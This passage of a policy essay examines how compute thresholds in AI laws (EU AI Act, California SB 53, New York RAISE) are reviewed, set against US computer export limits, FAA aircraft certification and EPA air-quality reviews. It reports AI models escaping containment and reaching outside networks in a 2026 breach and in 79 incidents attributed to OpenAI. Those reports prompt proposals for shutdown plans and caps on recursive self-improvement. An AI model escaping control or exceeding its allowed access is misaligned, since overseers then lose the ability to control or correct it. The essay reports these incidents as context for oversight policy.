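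The act's scheduled reviews do less to keep the compute threshold current. The Commission must consider once a year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but neither list depends on training compute. The first full evaluation of the act is due by August 2, 2029. Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls at the lower rate of 2.5-fold a year, an ability that took 10^25 training operations in August 2024 would take only about 10^23 by then.

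By late 2026 the Commission had not used its power to amend the threshold, which was still 10^25, and it does not appear to have designated any model below that level. The panel had had little time to issue alerts, because the provision on them began to apply only in August 2026. The most important revision so far, the postponement of the high-risk rules, went through the ordinary legislative process and gave companies more time.

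### How California's November report came about

California's first broad review of its frontier AI law began with an executive order rather than under any of the law's schedules. Newsom issued the order in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, and it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. He also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813, which covers outside verification, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

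The four experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and the state's emergency office, and published the recommendations on November 18, about four months after the breach and 44 days before the Department of Technology's first report was due.

The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which now mostly write their own. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

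The governor's announcement does not propose a new figure for the compute threshold. Even with baseline standards for every company, the state would still need to define "powerful", because the announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful" models. Testing every small company's model at every stage would cost far more than the risk justifies.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who supports the proposals, said they include a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The announcement instead describes a power to impose a cap. A ban would apply from the start, whereas officials with a power to impose a cap would first have to decide when AI research had become automated enough to limit.

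Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

### The bills of December 2026

State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act in California on December 7, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as its sponsor. The bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency office would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

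Developers would also publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety work and how much for improving their models' capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify these reports. The office adjusting the limits would then have regular figures to work from, which nobody reviewing the 10^26 threshold has today.

Another San Francisco Focal report from a day later, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes a more conditional power. The emergency office could step in only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. A limit that already applies works even if officials are slow to notice a problem, but this power would depend on someone making the finding, probably with evidence that the developers hold. Legislators would also have to choose a baseline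 for "fast", and METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.4 to 1.9 depending on the baseline.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, without naming them. A ranking doesn't become outdated as a fixed compute threshold does, because there will always be a top five. But the sixth company could be nearly as advanced as the fifth, and a company might not know which it was until the state had measured its competitors. That uncertainty would fit badly with SB 53, which favors definitions that companies can apply before they start training.

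State Senator Jerry McNerney's bills would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement and require continuous oversight by the outside evaluators that SB 813 established. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. All the bills must still pass committees and votes in both houses, and legislators may narrow them as they narrowed SB 53.

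In November, Bonta's office also sued OpenAI, accusing it of failing to secure and monitor its tests and of disclosing the loss of control too late. Bonta said the company had since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks. The suit can't change SB 53's definitions, but it could bring out evidence that the act's reporting rule didn't.

### New York and Illinois

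New York and Illinois share California's definition of a frontier model, and each state's own legislature would normally have to vote to change it. A New York state office will give its first yearly advice on the definitions in 2028, a year after California's first.

| Law or bill | Who can change the main threshold | First scheduled review of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Full evaluation of the act by August 2029 |
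| California's SB 53 | The legislature | January 1, 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature | 2028 |
| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (proposed) | The state's emergency office, for the limits on self-improvement | Every quarter once in force |

New York could benefit from the delay if its office uses what California learns. But if California changes its definition in 2027 and New York doesn't, the two states' laws will no longer match. Each legislature may therefore wait for the other, or for Congress.

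### Fast updates and legislative control

Speed is the main argument for letting officials change a threshold. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 36% between quarterly reviews and by about 83% between yearly ones. No legislature can pass a new definition every quarter. The industry's critics support frequent updates, and so does OpenAI, which argues that AI policy should develop "openly and repeatedly", with stronger rules as capabilities evolve.

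Legislators have good reasons to keep the decision, though. A definition determines which companies have legal duties and can be fined, and voters can hold legislators responsible for that choice more easily than they can agency staff. The July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general decide which companies the law covered and then sue them for breaking it. An agency that can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too, perhaps with less public attention than a vote would get.

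The Carnegie Endowment expects California's first choices about which companies to cover to shape for years how the state handles AI risk. That is a reason to hold hearings before making those choices, and to make sure somebody can correct a bad one.

Officials with the power to update compute thresholds quickly haven't yet done so. President Biden's executive order let the Secretary of Commerce replace its threshold of 10^26 operations, but the number hadn't changed when President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. The European Commission has had similar power for longer and hasn't changed its threshold either. Officials with this power also need a deadline, and a duty to publish their reasons if they keep the old number.

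Voters could also delegate the power to adjust a threshold. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, included a compute threshold of 10^26 operations that a commission could adjust by regulation. This would give the commission a direct mandate, but voters would approve the power without knowing how the commission would use it.

The EU's procedure is a better compromise because elected bodies can stop a change but don't have to pass a new law each time the technology advances. California could get a similar result by letting an agency adopt a new threshold that takes effect six months later, giving legislators time to pass a law overruling it. Opponents can now keep an outdated threshold by preventing a vote, but under this procedure they would have to win a vote to keep it.

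### Whether dates or incidents prompt more review

So far, incidents have clearly prompted more reassessment than scheduled reviews have. The Hugging Face breach and the cases that followed it led to an executive order, a broad set of recommendations and a lawsuit within about four months, and the December bills soon after. The comparison is a little unfair because California's first scheduled review isn't due until January. Incidents also weren't the only cause. The governor's announcement also cites companies' growing use of AI to build new models, which METR had measured at Anthropic and which no single accident revealed.

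Reviews after an incident tend to focus on what went wrong. California's November proposals cover containment, shutdown and reporting, which the summer's escapes had made urgent. A compute threshold can become outdated without any accident, because a capable model below it may go unreported. If the law sets no review date, officials may have no reason to revisit the threshold until a model below it has caused harm.

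## How scheduled review has worked in export control, aviation and air quality

Governments had to keep technical rules current long before frontier AI models existed. The United States has used different triggers for review in different fields. The president could change the limit on computer exports at any time, aviation officials review an aircraft design when its manufacturer wants to change it, and the law requires a review of air-quality standards every five years.

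### A speed limit for exported computers

In the 1990s the US government required a license to send a fast computer to countries such as China, Russia and India, because such machines can help design nuclear weapons. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limit from 1992. The first two figures below applied broadly, and the rest to countries of concern.

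| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

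The export-control limit on computer performance rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials had to raise it because ordinary machines kept catching up, and nobody wanted to require export licenses for office equipment. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

Buyers could also link ordinary machines into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, describes clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, at a time when a single machine above 28,000 needed a license. Clusters were harder to operate than supercomputers, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have done. But GAO concluded that controls on individual machines couldn't keep this much computing power from the countries concerned.

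After American computers turned up at Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories, Congress required the president to justify each new limit in a report. Under the November 1997 law, the report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new limit could not take effect until 180 days after the report, a wait that Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. Taking a country off the list of concern required 120 days' notice.

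The waiting period for Congress applied only to the notification level, above which exporters had to tell the government about each planned sale. President Clinton raised the ordinary license limit immediately in August 2000, but the new notification level didn't take effect until February 28, 2001, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002). The law gave Congress time and information but no vote, so Congress would have had to pass another law to block a new limit.

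### What the auditors found

GAO found fault with the reasons for every change from 1996 to 2006. The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that concluded machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for that conclusion. Nobody in the executive branch had assessed the threat from selling the computers to countries of concern. The Energy Department finished a study of the computers' value to foreign nuclear programs two and a half years after the change. The number of licenses issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

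For the July 1999 increase, officials said that computers below the new limits were "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO pointed out in testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, that they had defined neither term. The reports supporting the two increases in 2000 left out clusters and covered only some military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the increase to 85,000 MTOPS was also inadequately justified.

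The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president's report named ten companies that would be selling machines of that speed by early 2002. GAO checked with all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that one was making them. The old limit of 85,000 MTOPS hadn't held exporters back much, either. In 2001 they had filed 16 license applications for computers at or above it, and the government had approved 15. The Commerce Department could have studied foreign availability itself, but senior officials told GAO they lacked the resources.

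The State Department accepted some of these criticisms but maintained that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. The department was probably right that the limit had to keep rising, but GAO's evidence shows that officials raised it too early in 2002, relying on what the companies that wanted to sell the computers told them. The requirement to give reasons didn't prevent any of the increases, though it did produce an excellent public record, which shows that the reasons were weak.

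Changing the unit of measurement took much longer than changing the number. In 1995 the Stanford study called MTOPS a poor basis for export control, but the government did not replace it until April 2006. One obstacle was that Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 law. Clinton recommended repealing those provisions in January 2001, but the House rejected a repeal by 217 to 207 in May 2003.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the new measure, which counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights it by processor type. Vector processors, the specialized chips in some supercomputers, have a weight of 0.9, and other processors have 0.3. A vector machine therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a machine with other processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. This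 made the limit stricter for the computers that mattered most to weapons designers. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report still hadn't fully covered the three required subjects.

### Aircraft that keep part of their old approval

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Its safety standards improve continually, but a manufacturer that modifies an approved design doesn't always have to meet all the newest ones. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with the size of the change. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to recheck almost everything, the manufacturer needs a new certificate and the whole aircraft must meet current standards.

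For smaller changes, the altered parts and anything they affect must meet current standards. But the manufacturer can use an older standard if the change isn't significant, or if the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety. Parts that the change doesn't affect keep their original approval.

The FAA wrote this rule to stop designs from becoming outdated without anyone noticing. In 1997, FAA officials warned that a series of small changes could add up to a substantially different aircraft. The final rule was published in the Federal Register in June 2000 and became mandatory for large airliners in December 2001.

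Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, was the fourth generation of an aircraft first certified in 1967. It had to meet some standards from 1967 and others from various later dates, including some after Boeing applied for approval in 2012. MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls.

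The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had followed its rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. But the rule didn't deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes, with how systems interact, or with how pilots respond. One of those systems, the MCAS software, began as a fairly mild aid in high-speed turns. Boeing later adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive.

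The experts recommended that the FAA evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, and set criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards. They also found some of the FAA's guidance out of date, including its assumptions about how fast pilots recognize and react to failures.

### Seven years of reform

In a December 2020 certification reform act, Congress told the FAA to improve its changed product rule and to consider a fixed age after which nobody could amend a type certificate. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), the research organization MITRE weighed the costs and benefits of an age limit and advised against it. MITRE preferred to identify the standards most critical to safety and restrict exceptions from them. This is better than a single expiry date because it concentrates the cost of compliance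 where outdated standards are most likely to hurt someone.

The FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee in April 2024, received 14 recommendations from it that December, and asked for more detail in July 2025. The committee replied in July 2026 with its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), which is largely about definitions. More than seven years after the second crash, reform of this rule had not gone beyond recommendations.

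Some of those recommendations could loosen it. The FAA decides whether a change is significant partly by considering how the relevant standards have changed since the original approval. The committee wants to remove that consideration, which would simplify the decision but give less weight to the age of a design's standards. The 2000 rule was meant to solve a similar problem. In June 2026 FAA officials also proposed a broader update of airliner standards, which they called "deregulatory" and expect to cut costs while maintaining or increasing safety.

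### Air-quality reviews every five years

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national standards for six common pollutants at least every five years and revise them if necessary. The EPA must base the standards on public health and welfare, without considering the cost of a stricter limit (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) Review*, 2025).

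The reviews have often run late, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). EPA completed reviews of ozone, the main ingredient of smog, in 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020, and of fine particles in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. All six intervals exceeded the five-year limit, though the last ozone review missed it by less than three months.

Because the deadline is a legal duty, citizens can sue when EPA misses it. Health and environmental groups sued over the late ozone review during the Obama administration. A federal court ordered EPA to decide by October 1, 2015, and on that day the agency lowered the limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion. In such a suit, the court can only set a date for the decision, so winning doesn't guarantee a stricter standard. In December 2020 EPA decided to leave the ozone limit unchanged, and New York and other states challenged that decision separately.

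Deadlines also slip after a review ends, and a tighter standard does little for people's health until officials apply it. The Sierra Club sued in 2023 because EPA hadn't ruled on 13 states that had failed to submit ozone plans, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. In *Coalition Sues Trump EPA for Failure to Implement Life-Saving National Soot Standard*, another group of plaintiffs said the agency had missed its deadline for identifying areas with too much soot.

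The act also requires an independent scientific committee of seven members, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The committee examines the evidence in public and advises EPA on whether to revise a standard. EPA can reject its advice but has to explain an important departure from it. Courts and campaigners can then compare the agency's decision with the committee's expert opinion.

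But the committee depends on the agency for meetings and documents. Bloomberg Law reported on a period when reviews of three pollutants had stalled. The committee's charter envisaged 12 to 15 meetings a year, and a former chair said of one review, "We could have closed that out by now". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*, in 2018 EPA announced measures to speed up its reviews and disbanded a panel of specialists that had supported them. The ozone review that nearly met its deadline came after these changes, so a deadline can be easier to meet if the agency consults fewer people.

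### Calendar, event and court order compared

| | Computer exports | Changed aircraft | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set off a review | The president's decision, at least once at industry's request | A manufacturer's application; for the rule itself, two crashes | A five-year deadline |
| Who could force one | Nobody, though Congress could demand reasons | The FAA for each design; Congress for the rule | Anyone entitled to sue |
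| Effect on the rule | Every new MTOPS limit was looser | Tightened in 2000; later reform unfinished | Ozone limit tightened in 2015, kept in 2020 |

Whether a review loosened or tightened a limit depended heavily on the question the reviewers had to answer. Export officials mostly asked whether buyers could get similar computers elsewhere. As computers improve, buyers increasingly can, so the limit goes up. EPA has to ask whether the current limit protects health, and new research can reveal harm at levels that once seemed safe. An AI law that schedules a review without saying what the reviewers must decide could lead to either looser or tighter safeguards.

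### Where the comparison with AI holds

The computer-export limit is the closest match to the AI compute thresholds. Both use a simple measure of computing power as a proxy for danger, and users can get around both by combining resources that the measure doesn't count together. Computer buyers clustered machines that didn't need a license, and AI developers can do roughly the same with distillation or extra computing at inference. In both cases, the regulated industry held much of the evidence. The export limit is also a warning about policy drift, because officials repeatedly updated the number but for a decade kept a measure they knew was poor.

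Aviation is a good guide to reviewing AI models that change after testing. A developer that adds tools, memory or teams of agents may test each addition and still miss their combined effect, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The comparison is imperfect because further training can alter a model's behavior in areas the developer didn't mean to change, while an aircraft's unchanged parts behave as they did before.

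California's annual review has a deadline, like EPA's air-quality review. But EPA has to decide whether to change the standard, while California's technology department only advises the legislature, so a lawsuit over a missed deadline could at most produce a recommendation.

### Where it fails

AI changes much faster than any of these subjects. If training efficiency improves 2.5- to 6-fold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 100 to 8,000 over five years. EPA's five-year schedule would be too slow to be useful, even if the agency kept to it. A notice period like the one Congress imposed on export limits is more practical. In 60 days the compute needed would fall by about 14% to 26%, a modest drop to accept so that legislators can examine a change.

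Ozone itself doesn't change between reviews. Reviewers return to it because scientists have learned more about its effects. An old standard is less well supported than when EPA set it, but no more dangerous. With AI, both the hazard and the knowledge of it change between reviews.

The hazards are also much easier to measure in the other fields. Instruments can record ozone in parts per billion, and researchers can compare the readings with illness across millions of people. Aviation officials can count crashes, and there are enough flights to estimate even a very low crash rate. Before the 737 MAX review, the worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Nobody has a comparable count of dangerous AI incidents or of the occasions when one could have happened.

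Export officials had a problem more like the one in AI. They could calculate a computer's speed from its specifications, but they didn't know what a foreign weapons laboratory would do with it. The government raised the limit even though, as the Stanford study's principal author told GAO, it didn't collect such information systematically.
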